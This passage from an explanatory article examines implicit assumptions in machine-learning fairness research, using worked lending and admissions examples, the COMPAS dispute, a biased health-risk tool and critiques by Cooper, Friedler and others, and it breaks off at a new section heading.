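# Surfacing implicit assumptions in machine-learning fairness research: interdisciplinary methods and their effects

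## What is an implicit assumption in fairness research?

An implicit assumption is a premise that a conclusion needs but that its author has not stated. Research on fair machine learning studies how automated decisions treat different groups of people and how to make that treatment fairer. It usually examines programs that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra medical care or release before trial. Papers in the field consist largely of data, equations and proofs, but they also depend on claims about what fairness requires, what the data measure and how society works. Authors often leave these claims unstated.

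Lending is one of the field's stock examples, and a small made-up bank is enough to show where such premises come in.

### A classifier, its mistakes and three metrics

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. A bank might build one from its records of past borrowers. A learning algorithm looks for patterns that link what the bank knew about each borrower (income, debts, employment) to whether they repaid, and the classifier applies those patterns to new applicants. It usually computes a score that estimates how likely each applicant is to repay, and approves everyone above a threshold.

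Such a program can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an approved applicant who defaults, which loses the bank money. A false negative is an applicant who would have repaid but is refused the loan. Which outcome counts as "positive" is only a convention. In criminal justice it is the bad outcome, so a positive prediction means that a defendant is predicted to reoffend.

A fairness metric is a formula that compares a model's outputs or errors across groups or individuals. Write Ŷ = 1 when the bank approves an applicant, Y = 1 when the applicant would repay, S for the score, and G for the applicant's group, A or B. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups:

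P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeated two older objections to this metric. A bank could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, so long as the percentages matched. And wherever the groups repay at different rates, the metric rules out even a classifier that never makes a mistake. They proposed equal opportunity instead, which compares only the people who would repay:

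P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

This is equivalent to requiring equal false negative rates, and it places no condition on people who would default. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates.

Calibration starts from the score and works towards the outcome. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines it as the requirement that a given score mean the same thing in each group, for every value s:

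P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

Some authors ask for more, namely that 80 per cent of the people with a score of 0.8 really do repay.

Now suppose that the bank receives 100 applications from each group. All the numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants who would default | 50 | 80 |
| Approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
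| Approved, would default | 10 | 16 |
| Approval rate (demographic parity) | 50% | 32% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay (equal opportunity) | 80% | 80% |
| Repayment rate among those approved (calibration) | 80% | 50% |

This classifier is fair by the standard of equal opportunity. It also satisfies equalized odds, because the false positive rate is 20 per cent in both groups. But it is unfair to Group B by the standard of demographic parity. It also fails calibration, if "approve" and "refuse" are treated as the only two scores, because approved applicants have an 80 per cent chance of repaying in one group and a 50 per cent chance in the other.

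### Why the metrics cannot all hold

The bank could try to remove the differences in the table, but each fix would create another problem. If it raised Group B's approval rate to 50 per cent, it would approve 50 people from a group in which only 20 would repay, so at least 30 of those loans would go bad. If it instead aimed for 80 per cent repayment among approved applicants in both groups, and still approved 16 good borrowers in Group B, it could approve only 4 bad ones there, down from 16. Group B's false positive rate would then fall to 5 per cent, while Group A's would stay at 20 per cent.

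The source of the trouble is the base rate, the share of each group that would repay, which is 50 per cent in Group A and 20 per cent in Group B. Chouldechova gives the equation that ties the quantities together. With p for the base rate, PPV for the share of positive predictions that turn out right, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting approved borrowers. Approved good borrowers make up p(1 − FNR) of the group, and for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved defaulters. Dividing the approved defaulters' share of the group by the share of all defaulters, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ, except in degenerate cases such as a classifier that makes no errors.

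Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who have the predicted property, and equal average scores across groups among those who lack it. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and even approximately satisfying them requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), reviewing earlier proofs, lists every pair among demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration as incompatible. These conflicts arise when the conditions apply to the same output. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) instead requires calibration of the scores and equal error rates for the yes-or-no decisions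 based on them, and these two conditions can sometimes both hold.

The public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is an example. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both statements were true. Because the recorded reoffending rate was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones, a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates. The two sides disagreed about which statistic measures fairness, and Chouldechova's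 own view is that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### Premises left out of the argument

Consider a sentence that could appear in many papers: the classifier satisfies equal opportunity, so it treats the two groups fairly. The second half does not follow from the first. It needs at least the premise that fairness is a matter of how the bank treats people who would repay, and also the premise that the bank's records correctly identify those people. Someone who believes that past discrimination produced Group B's low repayment rate can accept every figure in the table and still reject the conclusion. (Fairness researchers use the word "worldview" for an assumption about how observed data relate to the qualities people really have.)

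A rough test for an implicit assumption is to suppose it false and see whether the conclusion still follows. An implicit assumption may be true, and leaving it unstated is not necessarily a fault, since any argument omits things its readers already accept. It becomes a problem when readers would have disputed it had they seen it, or when someone applies a method in a setting where the assumption no longer holds. More than one premise can usually fill the same gap in an argument, so a critic who supplies one may attribute to the author a view the author does not hold.

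More data of the same kind will not settle such disputes. Hardt and colleagues call a metric "oblivious" if it depends only on group, outcome and prediction, as equal opportunity and demographic parity do. They proved that no oblivious metric can distinguish certain situations that have different underlying structures but produce identical statistics, even though people might judge those situations quite differently. Anyone who does judge them differently must rely on an assumption that goes beyond those statistics.

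### Four kinds of assumption

A mathematical assumption is a condition that a proof needs. For example, a researcher might prove that a training procedure always finds the loan model with the lowest possible error. The proof may require the error function to be convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that a procedure that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a minor dip. If the bank's error function has several dips, the proof does not apply.

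Researchers make modelling assumptions when they turn a real problem into data, variables and a mathematical objective. The invented table includes a count of refused applicants who would have repaid, which no real bank has. A bank observes repayment only for the people it lent to, and if it trains a classifier on them alone, it assumes that they resemble all applicants. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) catalogues this assumption along with many others. One is that each decision is independent, although refusing a loan to one family member may affect whether another can repay. Another is that the bank can only grant or refuse a loan, when it might also offer a longer one at lower interest.

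A measurement assumption links a recorded number to a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly. Reliability as a borrower is a construct, and past repayment is the usual stand-in for it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that some repayment records cover only loans from formal banking institutions, while immigrant communities, at least historically, did more of their lending informally. Those records then understate how reliably these borrowers have repaid. These errors can be large. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, describe a widely used health-risk tool that assessed roughly 200 million people a year in the United States and used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. Black patients faced more barriers to care, so less was spent on them. They made up 17.7 per cent of the patients the tool selected for extra help, and Obermeyer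 and colleagues, who uncovered the problem in 2019, calculated that correcting it would raise the figure to 46.5 per cent.

Normative assumptions concern what is good, fair or owed to people. For example, standard measures of a classifier's performance count every false negative equally, which assumes that a wrongful refusal does the same harm to everyone. Mitchell and colleagues compare a loan applicant who wants the money for an education with one who wants a similar sum for a holiday home. Few people would call those refusals equally bad.

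The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. This rule reflects a view about how long a failure should count against a person, although it looks like a rule about measurement. A lender might well predict better with the older records.

### Why papers state some assumptions and omit others

Machine-learning researchers routinely state their mathematical assumptions because their proofs depend on them. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (Cooper, 2020) gives the example of batch normalisation, a popular technique for speeding up neural network training, whose inventors openly made a simplifying assumption they knew to be false. Readers accept such assumptions because stating them shows the limits of the guarantee and lets other researchers relax them and see what changes.

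A proof doesn't require an author to state normative assumptions as it does mathematical ones. The mathematics can be correct even if the author never mentions the assumption that all wrongful refusals count equally. Many normative choices are also made before a technical paper begins. Mitchell and colleagues observe that much of the technical discussion takes as given the system's goal, the people subject to it and the options open to the decision-maker. Convenience probably plays a part as well. Demographic parity is often the easiest metric to handle mathematically, so an author can adopt it for that reason and take on a view of fairness without arguing for it.

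Nobody in this discussion has counted how often fairness papers leave their assumptions unstated. Cooper argues that unstated normative premises lead some papers to unclear or contradictory conclusions, but calls the work preliminary and draws on a handful of publications. Mitchell and colleagues write that researchers make such choices "often implicitly", which is an informed judgement rather than a measured rate. Cooper recommends that researchers write down their normative assumptions as they do their mathematical ones, and enlist social scientists if they lack the expertise to do it alone.

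### From a workshop to a field

By 2020 social scientists were already taking part in the field's main meetings. The series began in 2014 with *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Its organisers called it interdisciplinary, but most of the questions they posed were for computer scientists, such as how to keep a classifier accurate while removing discriminatory bias. A separate conference, FAT*, followed in New York in February 2018 and was later renamed FAccT. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021, allowing more than one label for each. It put 61 per cent under science and engineering, 30 per cent under the humanities, social sciences and arts, 11 per cent under philosophy and 10 per cent under law, and found that legal, social-science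 and ethical work grew over the period. The call for papers for FAccT 2027 has a focus area named "Normative foundations and implications".

The newcomers used the same words with different meanings. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) attribute part of the bitterness over COMPAS to a lack of clarity about how each side was assessing fairness. They argue that collaborators need shared tools to expose "the politics and assumptions that inform the various definitions". Laufer and colleagues' survey of people affiliated with the conference produced a similar recommendation from inside the community, that its scholarship examine the assumptions it takes for granted. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, however. Outsiders were useful here because a premise that everyone in a discipline shares is hard to notice from within it.

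Much of the fairness literature still does not address a specific domain, such as health or employment. In *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Lenders and Oloo (2024) classified 1,570 computer science and law papers using their titles and abstracts, and found that 28 per cent of those from 2023 dealt with a specific domain, up from 12 per cent in 2016. When a method is designed for no particular domain, whoever applies it has to decide what "repaid" or "needs care" should mean.

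The people who apply fairness research are often not researchers themselves. Fairness researchers publish peer-reviewed definitions, proofs and experiments. The senior computer scientists interviewed for *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) are typical of the more established researchers. They hold doctorates, lead research projects and work on fair AI in European laboratories. Practitioners build, manage or assess machine-learning systems at work, usually under deadlines and for an employer that wants a product. They make assumptions too, and *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025) examines how they understand them. Cooper, Mitchell and colleagues, and Laufer and colleagues were all writing about research, but most studies of whether checklists and similar tools change conduct have looked at practitioners. Even if a checklist changes how a bank's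 product team works, it may not affect how researchers write papers.

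## Which hidden assumptions has outside scrutiny found?

Some of the field's closest critics are computer scientists. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) asked why papers that each looked consistent defined fairness in ways that seemed to contradict one another. They answered that the definitions rest on different unstated beliefs about how data relate to people. Later critics borrowed from law, sociology and the social sciences' theory of measurement, and some analyzed individual papers step by step. Almost all of this criticism concerns published research, with the main exception being a commercial health tool that practitioners built.

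### Construct space, observed space and two worldviews

Friedler and colleagues describe decisions about people using three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities that a decision-maker would use if it could see them. In their running example, a college might want applicants with grit, the tendency to persevere towards a goal. The observed space contains what the college can record, such as answers to a questionnaire about grit. The decision space contains the outcomes, such as admission and refusal.

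An algorithm only ever turns observations into decisions. Fairness, on their definition, links decisions to constructs: people who are similar in the qualities that matter should receive similar decisions. Let d be the distance between two people in the construct space, or between two outcomes in the decision space. Let f be the rule that assigns outcomes, and let ε and ε′ be small tolerances. Then for any two people x and y:

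d(x, y) ≤ ε ⇒ d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′

Nobody can check this condition directly, because the first distance is unobservable. Calling an algorithm fair in this sense therefore requires an assumption about the construct space. Friedler and colleagues found two such assumptions, or worldviews, that recur in the literature.

"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that observation roughly preserves the distances between people. Under this assumption, two applicants with similar records are similar in ability, and a large gap in scores reflects a large gap in ability. "We're all equal" is the assumption that every group has almost the same distribution of the relevant quality, however much individuals differ. If recorded scores still differ between groups, the process of observation must have caused the difference. Friedler and colleagues use the term structural bias for cases where observation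 distorts distances between groups more than distances within them.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses simpler versions of both assumptions, without the tolerances, and has an example from criminal justice. If police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, recorded reoffending will differ between the groups even when actual reoffending does not, and a model trained on the records will reproduce the difference.

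### One gap in test scores, two remedies

In this invented example, a college has four places and ten applicants, five from each of two groups. It ranks the applicants by their scores on a test of ability.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 78, 68, 58, 48, 38 |
| Average score | 70 | 58 |
| Admitted if the scores are accurate | 90, 80, 70 | 78 |
| True ability if the groups are equal | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 |
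| Admitted if the groups are equal | 90, 80 | 78, 68 |

If the test scores accurately reflect ability, the college should admit the four highest scorers. Adding points to Group B's scores could give the last place to the applicant with 68 over a more able one with 70. But if the groups are equally able, the test understates everyone in Group B by 12 points, and the applicant with 68 has a true ability of 80. In that case, ranking by unadjusted scores is unfair, and the college should add the 12 points.

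The two worldviews disagree only about the fourth place, and the college can fill it without adopting either. Part of the gap could be real and part could be error, as Friedler and colleagues acknowledge. The applicant with 68 deserves the place if the test understates Group B's scores by more than 2 points. That is a narrower question than whether the groups are equal, and the college could investigate it by comparing how students from each group with the same score later perform. This would assume that the college's grades measure both groups equally well, though there may be better evidence about that assumption than about the test.

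Friedler and colleagues prove a guarantee for each worldview. If observations are accurate, a procedure that treats people with similar records similarly is fair. If the groups are equal, a procedure that gives them similar decisions overall does not discriminate. Neither guarantee holds when a designer combines a procedure with the wrong worldview. The first also fails for yes-or-no decisions, even under the right worldview, because any cut-off must separate some pair of nearly identical applicants. The theorems are conditional, so they do not establish which worldview is correct. Friedler and colleagues write that the choice depends on the task and on what the designer believes about the observations.

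"We're all equal" can also be a moral position. A college may accept that Group B's applicants are less well prepared, blame their schools, and hold that it should not count this against them. Friedler and colleagues treat both readings as one axiom because the mathematics is the same, but good data on preparation could refute only the factual one. An author who adopts the axiom without choosing a reading therefore leaves a normative assumption unstated.

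Friedler and colleagues' review of earlier work is less secure than their theorems. They find that virtually all methods implicitly adopt one worldview or the other, and they place *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2012) in the first camp. That paper introduced individual fairness, the requirement that a system treat similar people similarly, and took a suitable measure of similarity as given. Friedler and colleagues reason that nobody could know such a measure without trusting the observations, so they attribute that trust to the paper. But the paper does not need that premise, because a measure of similarity could just as well include the 12-point correction. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) makes essentially this argument. It holds that the important difference is between worldviews, and that either one can support rules for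 individuals or rules for groups.

### People's perceptions as the standard

The workshop paper in which Cooper called for explicit normative assumptions also contains close readings of two publications. The first, *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), describes an experiment that Srivastava, Heidari and Krause ran with members of the public. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected responses from 100 people about predicting crime and from 100 about predicting skin cancer.

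Each participant saw up to 20 pairs of hypothetical algorithms. Both algorithms in a pair made predictions about the same ten invented people. Participants saw each person's race, gender and true outcome, then said which algorithm was more discriminatory. After each answer, a program chose the next pair to identify quickly which of four metrics the participant was following: demographic parity, equal overall error rates, equal false negative rates, or an equal share of mistakes among positive predictions.

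Demographic parity matched 80 per cent of participants in the crime scenario and 73 per cent in the cancer scenario. No other metric matched more than 4 per cent, and the remaining participants matched none of the four. This surprised the researchers, who had preregistered predictions that participants would favour equal false positive or false negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine.

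Cooper objects that Srivastava and colleagues turn a survey result into a standard. They call their work descriptive, meaning that it records what people think about fairness without ruling on what is fair, but they also argue that the most appropriate metric is the one that "reflects people's idea of fairness in the given context". Cooper argues that to draw this conclusion they must assume that people are good judges of fairness, when people can be quite unfair. They must also assume that people broadly agree. Cooper's counterexample is affirmative action, the American policy of increasing the representation of historically marginalised groups in universities and workplaces, which some Americans regard as correcting an injustice and others as an injustice itself.

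The paper supports only part of this. Its central normative claim is stated openly in the introduction, where Cooper found it. The paper leaves the reason for that claim open, and more than one reason could support it. It also states that people subject to algorithmic decisions should have a part in defining fairness. Someone could hold that view and still think the public is often mistaken, just as a supporter of elections can think that voters often choose badly. This premise raises a different problem for the study, because it is a reason to ask the people whom a system will affect. The participants had no personal stake in the algorithms they judged, and 74 per cent of them described themselves as liberal, compared with 33 per cent of Americans.

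Srivastava and colleagues tested whether different groups of participants agreed, and they report no significant variation. In the crime scenario, demographic parity matched 78 per cent of women and 79 per cent of men, 80 per cent of liberals and 74 per cent of conservatives, and 82 per cent of white participants and 72 per cent of the others. This finding of agreement is weak because, with only about 30 non-white participants in a scenario, a difference would have had to approach 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

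Several premises that Cooper doesn't mention matter at least as much. Participants judged which algorithm was more "discriminatory", but the paper's conclusion is about which is fairer. The two algorithms in a pair always had the same overall accuracy, so participants never had to give up accuracy for equality. In a version of the task that displayed all four metrics, given to a smaller group of 20 people per scenario, demographic parity matched the choices of 17 people for crime but only 9 for cancer. The paper describes both results as a majority, although 9 of 20 is less than half.

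A separate survey did let participants weigh accuracy against equality. The cancer-screening algorithms ranged from one that was 94 per cent accurate overall, with 89 per cent for women and 99 per cent for men, to one that was 86 per cent accurate for both. Participants gave accuracy more weight for skin cancer than for flu, and Srivastava and colleagues conclude that people care more about accuracy than equality when the stakes are high. But the unequal algorithm was also three percentage points more accurate for women, so someone who cared only about the worse-off group would have chosen it too.

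### More data on the disadvantaged group

Cooper's second example is the fairness-accuracy trade-off, the claim that making a model fairer by some metric lowers its accuracy. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) argue in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that the conflict comes from poorer data about the disadvantaged group. They say historic differences in opportunity and representation make the recorded features (the information a classifier uses) a noisier reflection of that group's real qualities, so a classifier has more difficulty telling its qualified members from its unqualified ones.

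Their numerical example uses an exam whose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, qualified people average 4 and unqualified people 0. In the disadvantaged group the averages are 4 and 1, so the two curves overlap more. Half of each group is qualified. The most accurate pass mark lies midway between the averages, at 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged one. At those marks the college wrongly refuses 2.3 per cent of qualified people in the first group and 6.7 per cent in the second, which violates equal opportunity. Dutta and colleagues work with an approximate measure of error, but the exact percentages for the disadvantaged group follow from the curves:

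| Rule for the disadvantaged group | Qualified people refused | Unqualified people accepted | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate pass mark (2.5) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Pass mark that gives equal opportunity (2) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Equal opportunity with an extra feature | 2.3% | 12.3% | 7.3% |

Equal opportunity therefore lowers accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. Dutta and colleagues then prove that an "ideal" dataset always exists on which the same fair rule is also the most accurate one. The proof shows that such data exist mathematically, but not that real people resemble them. In the example, the ideal data lower the average score of unqualified people in the disadvantaged group from 1 to 0, which is not what most readers would expect from a correction for historical injustice.

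The table's last row shows how Dutta and colleagues propose to get fairer results for the disadvantaged group. If the college records one more informative feature about that group's members, the curves overlap less and the fair rule's error falls from 9.1 to 7.3 per cent. This improves fairness overall only if collecting the data does those people no comparable wrong. Cooper replies that data collection is often a form of surveillance and that American authorities have a long history of watching minorities, from Martin Luther King to Japanese Americans during the Second World War and non-white Muslims since 2001. The remedy would add to that burden for the disadvantaged group only.

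The theorem behind the remedy states that an extra feature makes qualified and unqualified people easier to tell apart if and only if it carries information about who is qualified that the existing features lack. This does not imply that anyone should collect more data. But Dutta and colleagues present data collection as a way to ease the trade-off "in the real world", so Cooper is right to ask what else that advice requires.

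Dutta and colleagues address this objection in the longer version of their paper, without mentioning Cooper. They concede that the burden might be unfair under "unconsented surveillance of entire populations", but argue that hiring, lending and health care are different because the applicant or patient has asked for something. A job applicant, for example, wants to get from a résumé check to an interview, and a patient in pain wants more tests. Cooper thinks that extra data collection might be tolerable in health care but would almost certainly be unfair for mortgages. The main question is whether consent means much when someone who refuses to supply the data may be denied the loan.

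Dutta and colleagues also point out that an institution can collect the extra feature from everyone. This would remove the unequal burden but weaken the remedy. Suppose the new feature in the exam example is equally informative about both groups. Classification improves for everyone, but the advantaged group's data remain better, and equal opportunity still lowers the disadvantaged group's accuracy by about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.4 without the feature. If the college collects the feature only from the disadvantaged group, the loss falls to about 1.6 points, so collecting it from everyone gives up more than half of that improvement.

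### Four assumptions about the trade-off

With Ellen Abrams, then at Cornell's Society for the Humanities, Cooper extended the criticism from single papers to a line of research. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, attribute four assumptions to it:

- Accuracy and fairness are inherently opposed.
- Strict mathematical equality is an adequate model of fairness.
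- Researchers can measure accuracy and fairness without considering historical context.
- Collecting more data on marginalised people is a reasonable way to reduce the trade-off.

Researchers who plot fairness against accuracy on a trade-off curve assume from the start that the two can't support each other. The same kind of curve describes a company with a fixed amount of steel, which can build more cars only by building fewer planes. The trade-off is usually called "the cost of fairness", though "the cost of accuracy" would describe the same curve. The usual wording implies that fairness is the goal that needs justifying.

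A limited version of the trade-off needs no such assumption. If a bank finds the most accurate classifier on a set of records, then looks for the most accurate one that also satisfies a fairness metric, the second search covers fewer options and so cannot find one that is more accurate on those records. The contestable step is treating accuracy on the records as accuracy about people. Dutta and colleagues themselves reject this step, and they open their paper by denying that fairness must reduce accuracy. Cooper and Abrams acknowledge such exceptions.

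They challenge the second assumption by returning to affirmative action, which treats people unequally to correct for past inequality. They conclude that metrics based on parity cannot capture this. The criticism is weaker against demographic parity. In the college example, the 12-point correction produces equal admission rates, so demographic parity can require corrective treatment. The criticism is stronger against equal opportunity, because that metric compares only people already recorded as qualified.

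The third criticism applies most widely. Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy by how often it agrees with the labels in past data, the recorded answers it learns to predict. If a bank used to refuse qualified black applicants and its records mark them as likely defaulters, a classifier that correctly approves such people today will be scored as less accurate. In that case, Cooper and Abrams write, the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy is between fairness and past unfairness. Their argument applies when a classifier learns to imitate past decisions. When it learns from actual repayment, refused applicants have no label, so the problem is missing data rather than false data.

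Cooper and Abrams go on to accuse the field of a contradiction, and here they cite Dutta and colleagues. Researchers, they say, admit that the labels are biased and then assume that the labels are true. Dutta and colleagues do assume true labels, but they place the bias elsewhere, in the features. An exam can be a poor guide to who is qualified even if the college's records of who turned out to be qualified are perfect. The two assumptions are consistent, and the paper makes the one about labels openly in its description of the set-up, with a footnote connecting it to "what you see is what you get". A critic can still call it unrealistic. (Cooper and Abrams also credit Friedler and colleagues with the theory that noisier data cause the trade-off, which is Dutta and colleagues' theory.)

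Historical context also includes a decision's later effects. Cooper and Abrams discuss research on bail by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who assume that policymakers want the rule with the greatest immediate benefit. That leaves out the possibility that detaining people now makes their later arrest more likely. Again, the researchers had stated the assumption, and Cooper and Abrams quote it, so the complaint is that the assumption is bad, not that it was undisclosed.

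They add a case to Cooper's earlier argument about the fourth assumption. One group of researchers did include the cost of collecting each feature in its model, but gave each feature the same cost for every person. Disclosing gender identity can expose a transgender person to discrimination that most other people would not face. Using the same cost for everyone therefore builds a normative assumption into the model, even though it looks harmless in the notation.

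Cooper and Abrams describe patterns in papers they selected and say they could not be exhaustive. Their work shows that these assumptions occur in the literature, but it does not estimate how many papers depend on them.

### When the measurement misses the construct

Social scientists have long had methods for checking whether a number measures what its users think it does, and Jacobs and Wallach brought these methods into fairness research in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argue that many of the harms attributed to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a concept, or "construct", and how someone has measured it. They break construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures its construct, into several questions: whether the measure looks plausible, covers the whole construct, agrees with other accepted measures of it, avoids tracking things it should not, and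 predicts what it should, and what happens once people start using it.

The health-risk tool that ranked patients by predicted medical cost shows why one question is not enough. Cost looks like a plausible measure of need, since sick people generally cost more to treat. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital with other information about their health. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a calibration check against cost would have found little wrong.

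The check against illness, however, showed that at the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for extra care, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which lowered their scores. The researchers estimated how many more black patients a corrected tool would select by running a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker black ones. They later worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84 per cent.

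This is the strongest case in the literature for looking for hidden assumptions, because the researchers could test the premise against data and measure the harm. But the data did not establish what the tool was for, and someone has to state the construct it is meant to measure before anyone can say that cost measures it badly. Predicted cost is a poor measure if the aim is to help the sickest patients, but a reasonable one if a hospital's only aim is to save money, in which case the disparity is a reason to object to that aim.

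Jacobs and Wallach apply the same reasoning to fairness. They treat it as a contested construct, one whose meaning people reasonably dispute, and each fairness metric as an attempt to measure it. On this view, people who argue over metrics are partly arguing over which idea of fairness the metrics should capture. The COMPAS dispute fits this description well because both sides had their statistics right.

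### Five errors of abstraction

Computer scientists simplify a problem by separating the part they want to solve from its surroundings. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit causes trouble when the goal is fairness, because much of what makes a decision fair lies in the surroundings. They name five errors, which they call traps. The group includes a legal scholar and a sociologist, as well as Friedler and Venkatasubramanian. The examples in the table are simplified.

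| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The model leaves out part of the system that has to be fair | A researcher equalises the errors of a bail score and ignores the judges who act on it |
| Portability | Someone reuses a method in a setting with different needs | A lender adopts a fairness method designed for hiring, where mistakes have other consequences |
| Formalism | A formula replaces a concept that also involves procedure and argument | Error rates are equal, but a refused applicant cannot learn the reason or challenge it |
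| Ripple effect | The tool changes the behaviour of people around it | Judges who receive a risk score begin to give less weight to rehabilitation |
| Solutionism | Nobody asks whether technology is the right answer | A court predicts who will miss a hearing when it could send everyone a reminder |

Cooper and Abrams consider the fairness-accuracy trade-off an example of the framing error, because the trade-off curve leaves out the history that produced the data and the later effects of a decision.

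The framing error is also the easiest to allege, because every model leaves something out. The criticism is strong when including the omitted part would change the conclusion. It does not weaken a proof that calibration and equal error rates conflict, because the proof concerns scores and holds whatever judges do. But suppose that a bail tool wrongly rates 20 per cent of harmless defendants as dangerous in each of two groups, and a researcher concludes that courts using it will treat the groups alike. If judges overrule half of those ratings in one group and a quarter in the other, and otherwise follow the tool, they will wrongly detain 10 per cent of harmless defendants in the first group and 15 per cent in the second.

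## How can researchers state and test their assumptions in writing?

The critics discussed so far mostly read other people's published papers. Authors could also look for assumptions in their own work before a reader does, and several researchers have proposed written procedures for this. Some are lists of questions, one is a two-hour exercise with a worksheet, and one involves running thousands of versions of the same analysis.

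### Stating an assumption, then changing it

Cooper ended the 2020 workshop paper by recommending that researchers state their normative assumptions as openly as their mathematical ones. Even an incomplete list would help, because writing it could expose a conclusion that doesn't follow. Cooper also recommended altering those assumptions, as researchers already do with mathematical ones, to see whether the conclusion still holds. Cooper takes this standard from the economist Edward Leamer, who wrote that an inference is not believable "if it can be reversed by minor changes in assumptions".

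Cooper's example is the advice to collect more data on a disadvantaged group. An author who gives this advice would first state the premise that the extra surveillance is acceptable, then treat surveillance as a constraint and ask how much of it a gain in fairness could justify. The answer might be none, or a few especially informative features.

To illustrate the procedure with invented figures, suppose a bank wrongly refuses 25 of every 100 Group B applicants who would repay, compared with 10 of every 100 in Group A. A researcher compares two replacements for the bank's classifier. One uses up to twelve monthly bank statements per applicant, and the other uses a single letter from the applicant's landlord. The bank would request these documents only from Group B. Both models approve the same number of people who would default, so the researcher prefers whichever one wrongly refuses fewer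 applicants who would repay.

| Most documents the bank may request | Good borrowers refused by the statement model (per 100) | Good borrowers refused by the letter model (per 100) | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | 14 | Statements |
| 9 | 12 | 14 | Statements |
| 6 | 15 | 14 | Letter |
| 3 | 19 | 14 | Letter |
| 0 | 25 | 25 | Neither |

Researchers who tested only the first row would conclude that the statement model is fairer. That conclusion depends on the assumption that a bank may reasonably demand many statements from each applicant. If the number is capped at six, the preference reverses. Researchers can't calculate where to set the cap, but they can report that the result switches somewhere between six and nine documents. Readers with different views about privacy can then see which model their view supports.

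Stating the premise as a number also draws attention to the paperwork each model requires, which the error rates leave out. If only 20 of every 100 Group B applicants would repay, there are 100 good borrowers among every 500 applicants. The bank would collect 6,000 bank statements from those 500 people under the full statement model and 500 letters under the letter model. The full statement model would therefore require 5,500 more documents to avoid three wrongful refusals.

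This example is unusually convenient because a researcher can raise or lower a cap on documents. The premise that fairness concerns only people who would repay can't be varied by degree, but an author could replace it, say by switching from equal opportunity to demographic parity, and check whether the same model still does better. Deciding which variations to try is harder. Leamer leaves this to the researcher, and an author who tries only mild variations will probably find that the conclusion is robust.

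Cooper and Abrams repeated both proposals a year later and added that stating assumptions is not enough. They also want researchers to consider how their own backgrounds affect what they take for granted. They also suggest modeling past discrimination explicitly. A researcher might begin with an estimate that one in ten Group B borrowers whom the bank recorded as defaulters had actually repaid, and then recalculate every model's accuracy on that basis. Cooper and Abrams acknowledge that such a model would bring its own normative assumptions. Neither paper tests the proposals on researchers, so the case for them rests on argument.

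### A catalogue of choices

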